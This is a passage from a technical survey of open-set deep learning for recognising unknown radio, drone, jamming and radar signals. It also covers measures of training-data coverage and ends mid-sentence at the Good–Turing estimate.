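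The complete system's F1 score on known and unknown signals together was 10% higher than that of the same design without the extra loss, 20% higher than with frequency features alone and 30% higher than with time features alone. Over all noise levels, it classified between 80.6% and 97.6% of signals correctly, depending on the signal type.

Gao and colleagues worked with recordings of real transmitters. Their public dataset contains 24 types of drones and flight controllers, plus a class of background signals. They trained on 20 of these classes and held out the other five as unknown types. Their network combines the local texture of a spectrogram with the positions of signals in time and frequency, and they trained it with a contrastive loss, as Raichur and colleagues did with theirs.

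The researchers then made artificial unknown signals. They trained a generator to imitate each known class and labelled the imitations that the network misclassified "unknown". They retrained only the last layer with this extra class and applied OpenMax. Because the earlier layers stayed fixed, the artificial signals remained close to the real unknown ones in the feature space. When the researchers retrained the whole network, it learned to distinguish the imitations from real signals, which was little help in recognising real unknown ones.

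The finished system identified 95.12% of known signals and detected 96.08% of unknown ones. Without rejection, it had identified 99.4% of the known signals, so rejection lowered that figure by about four percentage points. Of the signals it flagged as unknown, about one in six was a known signal. That share would grow if unknown drones were rarer than in the test. Ordinary OpenMax on the same network detected 93.84% of the unknown signals with almost the same accuracy on known ones, so the artificial signals improved detection modestly.

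The team used only indoor recordings and outdoor recordings from nearby drones, because signals from farther away were often too weak or missing. This made the task easier. The results also come from only one split of the classes into known and unknown.

Al-Jarrah and Alsusa (2026), in *Conditional-Hierarchical Open-Set Deep Learning for Robust Radio Signals Intelligence*, divide recognition into three steps. A network first decides whether a signal comes from a drone or a transmitter on the ground. It then identifies the drone model, or decides whether the ground transmitter is a radar or a civilian radio. The last step determines whether the drone is hovering or flying, or names the ground transmitter's waveform. Each step uses a classifier trained only for the branch chosen before it:

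$$p(y_1,y_2,y_3\mid z)=p(y_1\mid z)\,p(y_2\mid y_1,z)\,p(y_3\mid y_2,z)$$

To detect unknown signals, the design fits Gaussian mixture models to the network's features and scores. These models describe the training data as a sum of bell-shaped clusters, so they can represent a signal type with several variants better than a single centre can. The system combines the two models' results and rejects signals that lie too far from all the clusters.

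The three steps improved recognition of known types. Accuracy for one drone model in flight rose from 41.5% with three separate classifiers to 86.2%, and for one kind of AM signal from 69.1% to 83.6%. The network has about 1.65 million adjustable weights but often matched or outperformed a design with 27.8 million. However, Al-Jarrah and Alsusa give no results for unknown signals, so their method for detecting them remains unproven.

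A network trained on their dataset could also take a shortcut and tell the groups of signals apart by how the data was made. The drone signals are recordings made at 60 million samples a second, whereas the researchers simulated the radar signals at 100 million and the civilian ones at 200,000.

This design tests for unknown signals before the first step of its hierarchy and gives a rejected signal no label, so it cannot identify one as "a drone, but not a known model". A hierarchy could in principle give such a partial answer, which would be more useful to an analyst than "unknown".

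### Is a good closed-set classifier enough?

Vaze and colleagues (2022) argued from experiments on photographs that networks with higher accuracy on known classes also tend to detect unknown ones better. On this view, a well-trained ordinary classifier with a simple score threshold can compete with specialised methods, and developers should improve the classifier first.

Part of the radio evidence fits this view. In the 2021 wireless-standard test, the open-set version of the network most often rejected the types that the closed-set version confused. A better classifier would probably group those types more tightly and leave more room for a strict threshold. Wei and colleagues also consider high accuracy on known types essential for detecting unknown ones.

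The results suggest that frequency features alone aren't sufficient when unknown signal types may appear. They performed about as well as time and frequency features combined when the test contained only known types, but the combination was clearly better once the test included an unknown type.

Gao and colleagues compared four systems, and their results support the same conclusion. The systems were their own, the image-recognition network ResNet with the same rejection method added, and two open-set systems by other researchers, S3R and UIOS.

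| System | Known types, no rejection | Known types, with rejection | Unknown types |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gao and colleagues | 99.40% | 95.12% | 96.08% |
| ResNet | 99.58% | 96.52% | 91.28% |
| S3R | 99.42% | 90.86% | 99.20% |
| UIOS | 99.63% | 95.12% | 93.92% |

UIOS had the highest accuracy without rejection, but it detected fewer unknown signals than Gao and colleagues' system at the same accuracy on known types. S3R detected nearly all the unknown signals but rejected many more known ones, so its result may reflect a stricter threshold rather than better features. The accuracies without rejection differ by less than a quarter of a percentage point, which is too little to test whether a much better classifier would detect more unknown signals.

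Specialised methods can also fail badly. The UIOS rejection method detected none of the unknown signals when the team attached it to their own network. They attribute such differences partly to the training loss, since UIOS needs a network trained with the UIOS loss.

The disagreement is about whether the features that separate known types also separate new ones. A network can distinguish a single tone from a chirp just by detecting whether the frequency changes. It could do this perfectly and still give a triangular sweep, whose frequency rises and falls, the same features as a chirp. A network trained on hundreds of varied classes must learn many more distinctions, so the argument from photographs may be weaker for recognisers that know only three to nine types of signal. Improving the closed-set classifier is a sensible first step, but developers of recognisers with so few types have good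 reason to add losses that preserve more information about each signal.

### Similar signals and heavy noise

No rejection rule can separate two signal types that produce the same features. Suppose a recogniser's novelty score follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 for both known and unknown types, and its threshold wrongly rejects 5% of known signals. If the average score is three points higher for an unknown type than for known ones, the recogniser correctly rejects 91% of the unknown signals. It rejects only 26% of them if the difference is one point, and 5% if there is no difference.

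In their 2023 study, Shebert and colleagues say that methods relying only on deep learning are weak at detecting unknown signal types that resemble known ones. They combine a neural network with "expert feature" classifiers, which check for synchronisation patterns that a wireless standard requires. A generic waveform may have a spectrum like 4G's, but it lacks the pattern that a 4G phone uses to connect. The combined system detected nearly 100% of unknown signals and identified 95% of known ones at an SNR of 15 decibels. It needed between a half and a seventh of the computation of the expert classifiers alone.

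This solution requires a published standard that specifies what a genuine signal must contain. Jammers follow no such standard, and analysts may not know which features a foreign radar needs to operate. They can still check a signal against known physical limits, but a new mode that stays within those limits would pass the check.

Noise makes different signal types look more alike. In the bell-curve example, if noise doubles the standard deviation, the three-point difference shrinks from three standard deviations to one and a half. If developers adjust the threshold to keep false rejections at 5%, detection of new types falls from 91% to 44%. If they leave it unchanged, detection falls only to 75%, but the recogniser wrongly rejects 21% of known signals.

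Noise can also make a recogniser more likely to label any signal "unknown", which can look like success at detecting new types. In the 2021 test, detection of unknown signals remained high below 0 decibels while accuracy on known ones fell sharply. Shebert and colleagues explain that very noisy signals look unlike the training signals and so get lower scores. RCAE-OWR also often labelled known jamming "unknown" when the JNR was below −2 decibels. A high detection rate for unknown signals is therefore meaningful only when reported with the rate at which the recogniser rejects known signals at the same noise level.

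Noise also makes it harder to sort the rejected signals. At a JNR of 10 decibels, the average F1 score of RCAE-OWR was 0.15 higher with two unknown types than with four. At 4 decibels, the difference was 0.65.

Gao and colleagues found the opposite error when they left stretches of background noise in their recordings. Their system still identified 94.6% of known signals but detected only 65.04% of unknown ones, compared with 96.08% after they removed those stretches. One possible reason is that many drones transmit intermittently. A recording made during a pause may contain only background noise, which is one of the known classes, so the recogniser could label it "background" even though an unknown drone is nearby. In that case, longer recordings or repeated decisions would help by giving the recogniser more chances to catch the drone transmitting.

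## New combinations and new sequences of known signals

Even a recogniser trained on every signal type it receives can encounter new mixtures or sequences of those types. New mixtures are easier to handle than new sequences. When signals were strong, one recogniser almost always identified mixtures that were absent from its training data. Research on new sequences has mostly used simulated radars and rarely tests what happens when a known radar changes its behaviour.

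### Counting the mixtures

With $C$ jamming types, the number of possible combinations is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{C}\binom{C}{k}=2^{C}-1$$

The five basic types give five single signals, ten pairs, ten triples, five sets of four and one set of all five, for a total of 31. Each new type roughly doubles the total, so ten types give 1,023.

*SKANet* treats each mixture as a separate class. The network identified 96.99% of its test signals, using a dataset of 405,000 simulated recordings of nine pairs, or 45,000 per pair. At that rate, 31 combinations would need about 1.4 million recordings and 1,023 would need 46 million. Software can generate that many, but real recordings take far more work. Zeng and colleagues point out that each measured mixture requires several coordinated signal sources, controlled power levels, repeated recordings and verified labels.

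Multi-label recognition decides separately whether each jamming type is present, so it does not need a class for every mixture. The network converts each type's score with the sigmoid function instead of softmax. Suppose the scores for single-tone, multitone, chirp, pulsed and partial-band noise jamming are 3, −4, 2, −3 and −5. The sigmoid outputs are 0.95, 0.02, 0.88, 0.05 and 0.01, so a threshold of 0.5 reports single-tone and chirp jamming. Softmax outputs must sum to one, so the single tone would get 0.73 and the chirp 0.27. Five sigmoid outputs can represent all 31 combinations of one or more types, including those with no training examples.

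### SPOC-Net and the six held-out mixtures

Zeng and colleagues designed SPOC-Net to learn mixtures without needing recordings of them to adjust its weights. They connected a satellite antenna and up to three jamming channels to a receiver by cable and made recordings of one millisecond each. The network trained on measured recordings of single jamming types and on mixtures that software composed from the clean signals behind those recordings:

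$$x = 10^{\Gamma/20}\,\frac{u}{\mathrm{rms}(u)}+v,\qquad u=\sum_{i\in A}a_i s_i$$

Here $A$ is the set of types in the mixture, $s_i$ is the clean signal of type $i$, and $a_i$ is its randomly chosen strength. The software scales the sum $u$ to a jamming-to-noise ratio (JNR) of $\Gamma$ decibels, adds fresh noise $v$ of unit power, and then computes the spectrogram. Adding the signals' separate power spectrograms would be simpler but less realistic, because where two equally strong signals overlap, it always gives twice the power of one. The actual combined power can be anything from zero to four times the power of one, depending on their phases.

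The researchers considered the 20 possible combinations of two or three types. They excluded the four that contain both single-tone and multitone jamming, because the two can be hard to tell apart on a spectrogram. They trained the network on ten of the remaining 16 combinations and kept six for the final test. Separate recordings of the ten training combinations helped them choose the best version of the network and its settings.

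SPOC-Net also estimates how many types are present, and it scores complete sets instead of deciding on each type alone. Without its adjustable weights, the score of a set $A$ is

$$S(A)=\sum_{k\in A}\log q_k+\sum_{k\notin A}\log(1-q_k)+\log r_{|A|}$$

where $q_k$ is the estimated probability that type $k$ is present and $r_{|A|}$ is the estimated probability of that number of types. Suppose the network is almost certain of a tone and a pulsed signal but gives partial-band noise a probability of only 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 would leave the noise out. If the network also gives three types a probability of 0.8 and two types 0.2, the set with noise wins, because $0.4\times0.8$ is greater than $0.6\times0.2$.

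The final test used 14,220 measured mixtures, 5,333 of them from the six held-out combinations. An answer counted as correct only if it named every type present and no others. The researchers gave six other networks the same five outputs and the same list of 16 possible answers.

| Network | Ten training combinations | Six held-out combinations |
|---|---:|---:|
| SPOC-Net | 80.57% | 80.89% |
| ResNet18 | 79.00% | 62.12% |
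| ResNet18 with signal statistics | 80.45% | 59.48% |
| MSFF-KAN | 82.00% | 50.85% |
| ACSNet | 78.87% | 43.95% |
| TSFANet | 81.69% | 41.83% |
| AlexNet | 75.48% | 34.97% |

All seven networks could represent the held-out combinations in their output, but six of them were 17 to 41 percentage points less accurate on these than on the training combinations. A network needs multi-label output to name a new mixture, but that output alone is not enough. The six networks trained on measured mixtures of the ten combinations and may have learned some of them as single patterns. One held-out combination pairs a single tone with pulsed jamming, two types that occur together in the training mixtures only alongside partial-band noise. SPOC-Net identified 87.7% of the recordings of this pair, and the next-best network identified 19.8%.

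SPOC-Net's 19-point lead over ResNet18 reflects several differences. SPOC-Net trained on composed mixtures, while the other models trained on measured ones. It also averaged its answers over four versions of each test image, while the others used one. The researchers tested only one division of the combinations and did not report how results vary between training runs.

That division may have made the test fairly easy, because every pair of types in the held-out mixtures also occurs somewhere in the ten training combinations, sometimes as part of a triple. A harder test would combine two types that both appear in training but never together.

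### Weak ingredients

SPOC-Net's overall accuracy of 80.69% is an average over a wide range of signal strengths. About 85% of its errors occurred at the two lowest JNRs, −20 and −15 decibels.

| JNR | Mixtures of two types | Mixtures of three types |
|---:|---:|---:|
| −20 dB | 29.28% | 0.13% |
| −15 dB | 82.65% | 11.60% |
| −10 dB | 96.10% | 63.79% |
| −5 dB | 99.40% | 91.93% |
| 0 dB | 99.70% | 99.23% |

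At 0 decibels, SPOC-Net made nine errors in 1,778 recordings. Even if all nine involved held-out combinations, its accuracy on those would have been nearly 99%. With this equipment, it made few errors on strong mixtures of known types, whether or not the combination had appeared in training.

Triples are harder partly because the JNR measures the total power of the jamming. Three equally strong signals with a total JNR of −15 decibels each have a JNR of about −20 decibels, and an unequal mixture contains at least one signal that is weaker still. SPOC-Net typically erred by leaving that signal out. It reported only two types for 28.86% of the triples, but three types for 0.52% of the pairs. In its five most frequent errors, it identified two of the three signals correctly and missed a chirp or partial-band noise. Such an answer is useful, but a receiver that used it to choose countermeasures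 would leave one source of interference untreated.

Measured mixtures may still be better training data for recognising weak signals in familiar combinations. At −15 decibels, SPOC-Net identified 10.9% of the three-signal combinations included in training, compared with 40.4% for MSFF-KAN and 43.3% for TSFANet. The networks also differ in other ways, so the training data may not fully explain the gap.

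Composed mixtures also leave out some effects of real equipment. The composer only adds signals together, but an overloaded receiver can also create new ones. For example, two strong tones at 3 and 4 megahertz can produce extra tones at 2 and 5 megahertz, which might make a mixture look like multitone jamming. SPOC-Net did well on mixtures that had passed through a physical combiner and receiver, despite small effects of this kind. But the test used cables, which excluded reflections and the differing paths of signals from separate jammers, so it does not measure how SPOC-Net would perform at a roadside.

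### Unknown ingredients

Zeng and colleagues state that their test covers new combinations of known jammer types, not unknown ones. SPOC-Net always reports two or three of its five types, so it cannot report a single jammer, an absence of jamming or an unfamiliar waveform. If a tone arrived together with a jammer of a sixth type, at least one of the network's labels would be wrong.

A multi-label recogniser without that restriction could report only the tone. That answer would be correct but incomplete, and its high confidence would not indicate that a second jammer was present. Rejection methods for single signals also don't transfer directly, because one known signal can make the whole recording resemble the training data.

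Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) combined the two problems for radar jamming in *Open‐set recognition of compound jamming signal based on multi‐task multi‐label learning*, and tested simulated combinations left out of training. According to Zeng and colleagues, their method adds image reconstruction and extreme-value modelling to a multi-label classifier to detect unknown ingredients. Reconstruction suits mixtures because a network that can restore only the familiar part of a recording leaves the rest as error.

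*OSCJC* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) first separates the signal's components. One network, trained on many known jamming types, locates the region that each component occupies, and a second decides whether each component is a known type. In principle, the system can identify the tone and flag only the unfamiliar component that accompanies it. The first step is likely to be the weak point, because the second network cannot reject a component that the first has missed or merged with another. The study used both simulated and experimental data, and it reports higher accuracy than existing open-set methods.

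Multi-label output alone is not evidence that a recogniser can handle new mixtures. *JointHRRP-Net* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies the aircraft in the radar's view and, at the same time, four types of radar jamming, which can form 15 combinations. The training and test examples both cover all 15 combinations, so the test can measure how well the network separates overlapping signals, but not whether it recognises a combination that was absent from training.

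### From pulses to behaviour

A tactic is a sequence of signals over time, unlike a mixture, in which signals overlap. A multifunction radar switches rapidly between tasks such as searching the sky and tracking aircraft, choosing its waveforms as it goes. *Identification of Radar Emitter Type with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Apfeld, Charlish and Ascheid, 2020) describes such a radar as a system that speaks a language. Pulses are its letters, bursts of pulses are its syllables, and dwells, the periods during which the beam points in one direction, are its words. Dwells make up commands, and commands serve functions such as search and track. The radar's grammar is the set of rules for what can follow what.

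Other researchers use fewer levels. *Radar emitter identification based on typical parameter sequence*, for example, divides a radar's behaviour into operational modes, beam dwells and groups of pulses.

A recogniser that labels each snapshot separately cannot detect a change in the rules that set the order of signals, and longer snapshots help only if they cover the whole pattern. Adding a class for every possible sequence is even less practical than adding one for every mixture, because three functions in ten consecutive time slots can form $3^{10}$, or 59,049, sequences.

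Apfeld and colleagues tested how much can be learned from the order of a radar's signals. They simulated one airborne radar with three ways of dividing its time between tasks. One, called quality of service, weighs the benefit of each task. The other two follow fixed rules, and one set of rules is an improved version of the other. The three versions therefore behave like three radars that use nearly the same signals but follow different rules for ordering them.

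The researchers trained long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, which keep a memory of earlier inputs, to tell the three versions apart from sequences of up to 1,400 symbols. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. The networks could not distinguish the versions by their pulses or functions. They could identify the quality-of-service version from sequences of bursts, but they confused the two rule-based versions. They could tell all three apart only from long sequences of dwells. The charts for this test mark listening times of up to about three minutes.

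The best units for detecting a change in tactics may therefore be longer than pulses but shorter than functions. Functions are too general, since all three versions search, confirm detections and track. A sequence of pulses may be too short, since 1,400 pulses last only 0.14 seconds if a radar sends 10,000 a second.

### Scoring a sequence

Recognising three known grammars is a closed-set task. To notice a new one, a recogniser needs a measure of how unusual a sequence is. A Markov chain provides a simple one by learning how often each symbol follows another:

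$$P(s_1,\dots,s_n)=P(s_1)\prod_{t=2}^{n}P(s_t\mid s_{t-1})$$

Suppose a radar usually confirms a detection before tracking it. After a search, it confirms with probability 0.3 and goes straight to tracking with probability 0.01. After confirming, it tracks with probability 0.6, and after tracking, it confirms with probability 0.01. Starting from a search, the sequence "search, confirm, track" has probability $0.3\times0.6=0.18$, while "search, track, confirm" has probability $0.01\times0.01=0.0001$. Both sequences contain the same three familiar functions, but the second is 1,800 times less likely, so a probability threshold could flag it.

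A basic Markov chain predicts each symbol from only the previous one. For example, if a radar endlessly repeats "search, search, track", then in its recordings a search leads to another search half the time and to tracking the other half, and tracking always leads to a search. The Markov chain therefore assigns the same probability to "search, track, search, track" as to "search, search, track, search", although this radar never produces the first sequence. An LSTM network can learn the difference because it can store whether one search or two came before.

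In *Recognition of Unknown Radar Emitters With Machine Learning*, Apfeld and Charlish (2021) applied both kinds of model to open-set recognition. They compared six approaches in ten scenarios with different combinations of known and unknown emitters, and repeated the tests with corrupted data. The methods reliably recognised unknown emitters that used no known waveforms, even when the data was corrupted. Unknown emitters more similar to known ones were harder to detect.

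This is discouraging for the detection of new tactics. A known radar that keeps its waveforms and changes only their order is one of the harder cases, because it produces no unfamiliar symbol for a recogniser to detect. Labelling it "unknown emitter" is also misleading. The useful label would be "known emitter, unfamiliar behaviour", which requires separate scores for the signals and for their order.

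In *Modelling, learning and prediction of complex radar emitter behaviour*, Apfeld, Charlish and Ascheid (2019) trained LSTM networks that predicted a simulated radar's next emissions far more accurately than simple prediction strategies did. A run of failed predictions could alert an analyst to a change in the radar's behaviour, but the study did not test this.

### Unknown modes and new tactics

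Later work has concentrated on individual radar modes and the switches between them. *A Multialignment Task-Adaptive Method for MFR Mode Recognition on Few-Shot Open-Set Learning* (2024) deals with multifunction radars whose modes have hardly any training examples. The method generates artificial reference points to represent unknown signals and uses them to adjust the rejection boundary for each task. With five categories and one labelled example of each, it reached 96.73% accuracy. If this result holds for real radars, an analyst could quickly add a new mode to a recogniser after labelling a single recording of it.

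*Bayesian Non-parametric Hidden Markov Model for Agile Radar Pulse Sequences Streaming Analysis* (2023) addresses changes of mode as the pulses arrive. A hidden Markov model treats the radar's mode as a state the receiver cannot observe directly and infers it from the pulses. "Non-parametric" means the number of states is not fixed in advance, so the model can add a state when no existing one fits the pulses well. It can therefore separate an unfamiliar mode from the modes around it without a label for it.

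Both approaches can help with a new mode, but a new tactic may consist entirely of known modes. Apfeld and Charlish treated whole emitters as unknown, and the 2024 study concerns unknown signals within a recognition task. Neither result shows how often a recogniser notices a known radar using known modes in a new order, or how often it raises a false alarm when the order is normal.

There seems to be much less public evidence on new tactics than on new waveforms. A study of waveforms can test many types at once. *Identification of Radar Signals from the Spectrogram with Open-Set Deep Learning* (Scholl, 2025) reports 97% accuracy in classifying 50 radar emitters, then examines two methods for detecting unknown ones. The language experiments of 2019 and 2020 used only three versions of one simulated radar. Recordings of tactics are also harder to obtain, because a sensor has to follow one emitter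 for minutes, and any that armed forces hold are probably secret.

Lost pulses make the task harder outside a simulation. If a receiver misses 5% of a radar's dwells at random, a sequence of 20 arrives complete only 36% of the time, and each gap creates a transition that the radar never made. In the 2020 experiments, the LSTM networks were generally robust to missing and additional symbols. But those networks only had to choose between three known schedules. A few missing or additional symbols could matter more to a recogniser that looks for improbable transitions.

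An unusual sequence may also have a harmless cause. A multifunction radar schedules its work according to what it detects, so ten aircraft entering its range can replace much of its searching with tracking. The radar's scheduling rules have not changed, but a recogniser trained on recordings from quiet days could flag the new pattern as a new tactic. To avoid this, the recogniser would also need recordings from busy days, or information about the air traffic the radar was tracking at the time.

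## Measuring what a training set leaves out

A coverage gap is a range of possible signals or conditions for which a training set has few or no examples. Class sizes alone don't reveal most gaps, so developers first need a record of how each example was produced.

### What to record about each signal

| Factor | What to record | A gap that would otherwise stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Waveform class, or every type in a mixture | No mixtures of pulsed jamming and noise |
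| Parameters | Bandwidth, centre frequency, sweep rate, pulse width, repetition interval | Every chirp has the same slope |
| Noise level | SNR or JNR, and the bandwidth it refers to | No weak examples of a rare type |
| Receiver | Model, antenna, gain, sampling rate, recording length | All the jamming came through one antenna |
| Site | Location, surroundings, distance, movement | No moving jammers |
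| Device | The individual transmitter | Thousands of recordings of two jammers |
| Timing | Date, start, duration, order of signals | Everything comes from one afternoon |

Much of this information is easy to store during recording but hard to reconstruct later. The Signal Metadata Format (SigMF) is a standard for storing it with the IQ samples. *CorteXforge* (2026), a system that generates datasets on real radio equipment, uses SigMF to store the receiver's model, gain and centre frequency, along with the transmitter's modulation, timing and distance. *CSRD2025* (2025) stores similar metadata for simulated signals, plus the hardware imperfections of each transmitter and receiver. Intercepted signals are harder to document because the analyst knows the receiver but has to estimate most facts about the transmitter, and may never learn which device it was.

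Incomplete metadata can make two different conditions look the same. *The RFML Ecosystem* (2020), a paper on machine learning for radio signals, compares two signals that both have an SNR of 0 decibels but very different sampling rates. If the sampling rate is ten times what the signal's bandwidth requires, about nine-tenths of the noise lies outside the signal's band. Filtering out that noise can raise the SNR to about 10 decibels. If a dataset listed only the original SNR, the two signals would appear equally difficult.

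A training set can also cover a wide range unevenly. The captured signals in *Training Data Augmentation for Deep Learning Radio Frequency Systems* (2020) have estimated SNRs from −10 to 80 decibels, but most are below 20, so the top two-thirds of the range contains a minority of the examples. Detecting this imbalance requires an SNR estimate for each recording.

### Combinatorial coverage

Software testers have found that interactions among a few components cause nearly all failures, so they check combinations of settings as well as each setting alone. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, apply the same idea to training data. A $t$-way combination fixes the values of $t$ factors, so "chirp, at the roadside" is a two-way combination, or pair. The coverage of a dataset $D$ is

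$$CC_t(D)=\frac{|D_t|}{|U_t|}$$

where $D_t$ is the set of $t$-way combinations that occur in the data and $U_t$ is the set of all valid ones. Impossible combinations, such as a steady tone with a sweep rate, don't count.

Suppose a developer tracks five factors with three values each: jamming type (single-tone, chirp or pulsed), JNR (low, medium or high), receiver (A, B or C), site (road, hall or field) and speed (parked, slow or fast). There are ten ways to choose two factors, and nine pairs of values for each choice:

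$$\binom{5}{2}\times 3^2=90$$

A training set that contains 63 of the 90 pairs has 70% pairwise coverage. The list of the 27 missing pairs is more useful than the percentage. If the set has nothing from the field and nothing from receiver C, those two omissions account for 23 of the 27.

A set that lacked only the field recordings would be missing 12 pairs and score 87%, a high score for a recogniser with no data from one of its three sites. If the developer had never listed the field as a site, there would be only 78 possible pairs and the same data would score 100%.

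Eleven well-chosen recordings can cover all 90 pairs, although the five factors have 243 complete combinations. The one-setting-at-a-time design of Wielenberg and colleagues would also need 11 recordings here, but it would cover only 50 pairs because it never combines two non-default values. Even the better set contains at most 110 of the 270 three-way combinations, and it is far too small to train a network.

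*RadarML* (2026), a dataset of radar pulses transmitted over the air, contains 1,000 pulses for each combination in a grid of modulation, centre frequency, bandwidth and pulse width. Because these settings are published, omissions are easy to spot. For example, the linear chirps have five centre frequencies, but the constant-frequency pulses have only four, omitting the one that matches the receiver's own centre frequency. Even a full grid gives no information about factors outside it, such as the recording site.

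### Comparing training data with conditions of use

Few users need every combination. The set-difference form of the measure compares the training set $S$ with the target conditions $T$ in which the recogniser will work:

$$SDCC_t(T\setminus S)=\frac{|T_t\setminus S_t|}{|T_t|}$$

The gap is the share of target combinations that the training set lacks. If the training set contains 63 of the 90 pairs, and an operator expects to meet 60 of the 90 but only 45 of those are in the training set, the gap is 15/60, or 25%. With the same training set, the gap could be anywhere from zero to 45%, depending on which 60 pairs the operator expects.

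The result also depends on how developers divide continuous factors into bands. *AWSPNet* (2025) describes a network that recognises radar targets and jamming. Its training data had a carrier frequency of 10 gigahertz and SNRs from −6 to 10 decibels, while its test data covered 8 to 12 gigahertz and −10 to 15 decibels. Five carrier frequencies one gigahertz apart and five SNR bands of 5 decibels give 25 pairs to cover. The training data falls in four of them, so the gap is 84%. If the whole frequency range counted as one band, there would be five pairs and the gap would be 20%. Developers should therefore choose bands based on what they know changes a signal's appearance, and publish them with the score.

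Both measures treat a pair as covered if it occurs once. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021) note that earlier coverage measures depend only on whether a combination is present or absent. Lanus and Freeman (2025), in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, call for more work on how often combinations occur, because this affects what a model learns. A simple correction is to require a minimum count. With a minimum of 20 recordings, noise jamming in the first German highway dataset would count as uncovered because it has only about six training examples.

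### Does coverage predict errors?

Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) proposed the set difference as a way to predict how a model trained on one dataset will perform on another. In their example, a model trained to recognise aircraft in images of southern California performed worse in the north, but a model trained on northern images performed just as well in the south. Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024) report that the northern images contained 98% of the southern combinations, while the southern images contained 88% of the northern ones. The measure correctly indicated which model would transfer worse, but a single comparison between two regions is weak evidence, since a guess would have been right half the time.

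Cody and colleagues ran a more detailed test on handwritten digits. They trained a network on 9,000 upright images and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether its shape includes a closed loop, its average brightness, and where it fell in the feature space of an autoencoder trained on upright digits, which was divided into regions.

| Rotation | Accuracy | Training pairs absent from rotated images | Rotated-image pairs absent from training |
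|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0° | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| 15° | 95% | 4% | 7% |
| 30° | 75% | 6% | 5% |
| 45° | 44% | 9% | 10% |
| 60° | 27% | 15% | 7% |
| 75° | 20% | 25% | 7% |
| 90° | 17% | 28% | 9% |

The third column rises steadily as accuracy falls, which supports a link between coverage and error. The last column measures what the training set lacks, which is what a developer would normally want to know, but it stays between 5% and 10% while accuracy drops from 95% to 17%. The link also disappeared when the researchers left out the autoencoder regions, the only factor that changed much with rotation.

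Coverage was more useful for picking out difficult images. At 45 degrees, the network identified 49% of images whose pairs all occurred in training and 18% of images with at least one new pair. A new pair was therefore a good warning sign, but the network still got about half of the images without one wrong. The digit was one of the factors, so sorting images this way requires the correct label, which a receiver in the field doesn't have.

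In another experiment, Cody and colleagues compared a network trained at 15 degrees with one trained at 0, 15 and 30 degrees. They tested both on 30,000 images at 30, 45 and 60 degrees. The wider training set cut the number of uncovered images from 1,337 to 232, and overall accuracy rose from about 73% to 84%. Most of the gain came from images that the wider set covered, whether or not the 15-degree set had also covered them. Accuracy on these images rose from 75% to 85%. The wider set also had a third more images and included one of the test angles, so better pairwise coverage can explain only part of the improvement.

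These results answered an earlier criticism by Li and colleagues, who had found no correlation between coverage and errors on natural images. Both findings can be correct, because Li and colleagues measured which parts of a neural network a test set activates, whereas Cody and colleagues measured combinations in the data.

*Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (Cody and Freeman, 2023) extended the test to six small public datasets on subjects such as wine, rice and tumours. It compared the share of training combinations missing from correctly classified examples with the share missing from misclassified ones. The two shares differed in nearly every case, but by amounts that varied greatly between datasets. Transforming the features to move the classes further apart increased the difference in 10 of 18 comparisons and reduced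 it in all three for rice. Group size may explain part of the pattern, because an accurate classifier makes few errors, and a handful of misclassified examples will contain few of the training combinations wherever they lie in the feature space.

The choice of factors matters as much as the formula. Lanus and Freeman describe an experiment on satellite images of aircraft in which researchers left one combination at a time out of the training set, trained a model from scratch, and compared its performance on test images with and without that combination. Image resolution, landscape and hour of day affected both precision and recall, season affected only recall, and the camera's angle affected neither. A similar experiment on jamming could show, for example, whether the receiver matters more than the jammer's speed.

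In these tests, coverage predicted that performance would drop and identified harder examples, but it didn't reliably predict the error rate. The tests all used images or small tables of data, so they are only indirect evidence of how well coverage would work for radio signals.

### Density and distance in feature space

Developers can also measure how crowded the training examples are around any point in a network's feature space. A common density estimate places a small bell-shaped bump on each of the $n$ training examples and averages them:

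$$\hat p(z)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K_h(z-z_i)$$

Here $z$ holds the features of the signal being checked, $z_i$ holds those of training example $i$, and $K_h$ is a bump of width $h$. A low value means that the training set has few examples near $z$. The distance to the nearest examples gives similar information. Both methods work without named factors, so they can reveal sparse regions that nobody thought to list.

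DataEval, a software library for checking datasets, flags examples that have too few neighbours within a given radius. The default minimum is 20 neighbours. In adaptive mode, the user also chooses what share of the examples to flag, 1% by default, and the software sets the radius to match. This share is the same however good or bad the dataset is, so adaptive mode ranks examples by isolation but doesn't measure overall coverage. DataEval also flags only examples already in the dataset, so it can lead an analyst to a sparse region but can't identify an empty one.

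A more serious weakness is that the network learned its features from the same skewed data. If it gives triangular sweeps the same features as chirps, the density around a triangular sweep is high, and the training set appears to cover a waveform it has no examples of.

The formula can also mislead. *M3-Score* (2026), a study of artificial medical images, tested two measures of how well generated images cover the variety of real ones. The researchers removed up to 80% of the generated images, which should have lowered both scores. One score fell, but the other, k-nearest-neighbour recall, rose at all 12 layers of the network that supplied the features. This measure draws a ball around each generated image, just large enough to reach a set number of neighbours. When neighbours are removed, the balls grow and the remaining images seem to cover more. A sparse set of jamming recordings could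 look broad for the same reason. Developers can test a measure by deleting known parts of a dataset and checking that the score gets worse.

Measuring a training set by the physical properties of its signals avoids dependence on learned features. Clark and Michaels (2022), in *Quantifying and Extrapolating Data Needs in Radio Frequency Machine Learning*, estimated the joint density of SNR, frequency offset and sample-rate mismatch in captured signals. Such an estimate can reveal that strong signals with large frequency offsets are rare, even if the set covers a wide range of each property.

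*Generalization Theory for Through-the-Wall Radar Human Activity Recognition* (2026) instead measures distance by adding up weighted differences in the person, the viewing angle and the wall, then finds the training condition closest to the intended one. In the theory, a smaller distance lowers an upper limit on the error, though the actual error may be far below that limit. For jamming, differences in receiver, site and waveform parameters could replace those in people and walls. Misleading features do not affect such a measure, but it again includes only the factors that somebody chose.

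### The Good–Turing estimate

A statistical method from the 1940s can estimate how often unseen types will appear without a list of what they might be. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the problem to Alan Turing and Irving J. Good's work at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. The quantity of interest is the missing mass, the probability that the next observation belongs to a type absent from the sample. If $f_1$ types occur exactly once among $n$ observations, the Good–Turing estimate is

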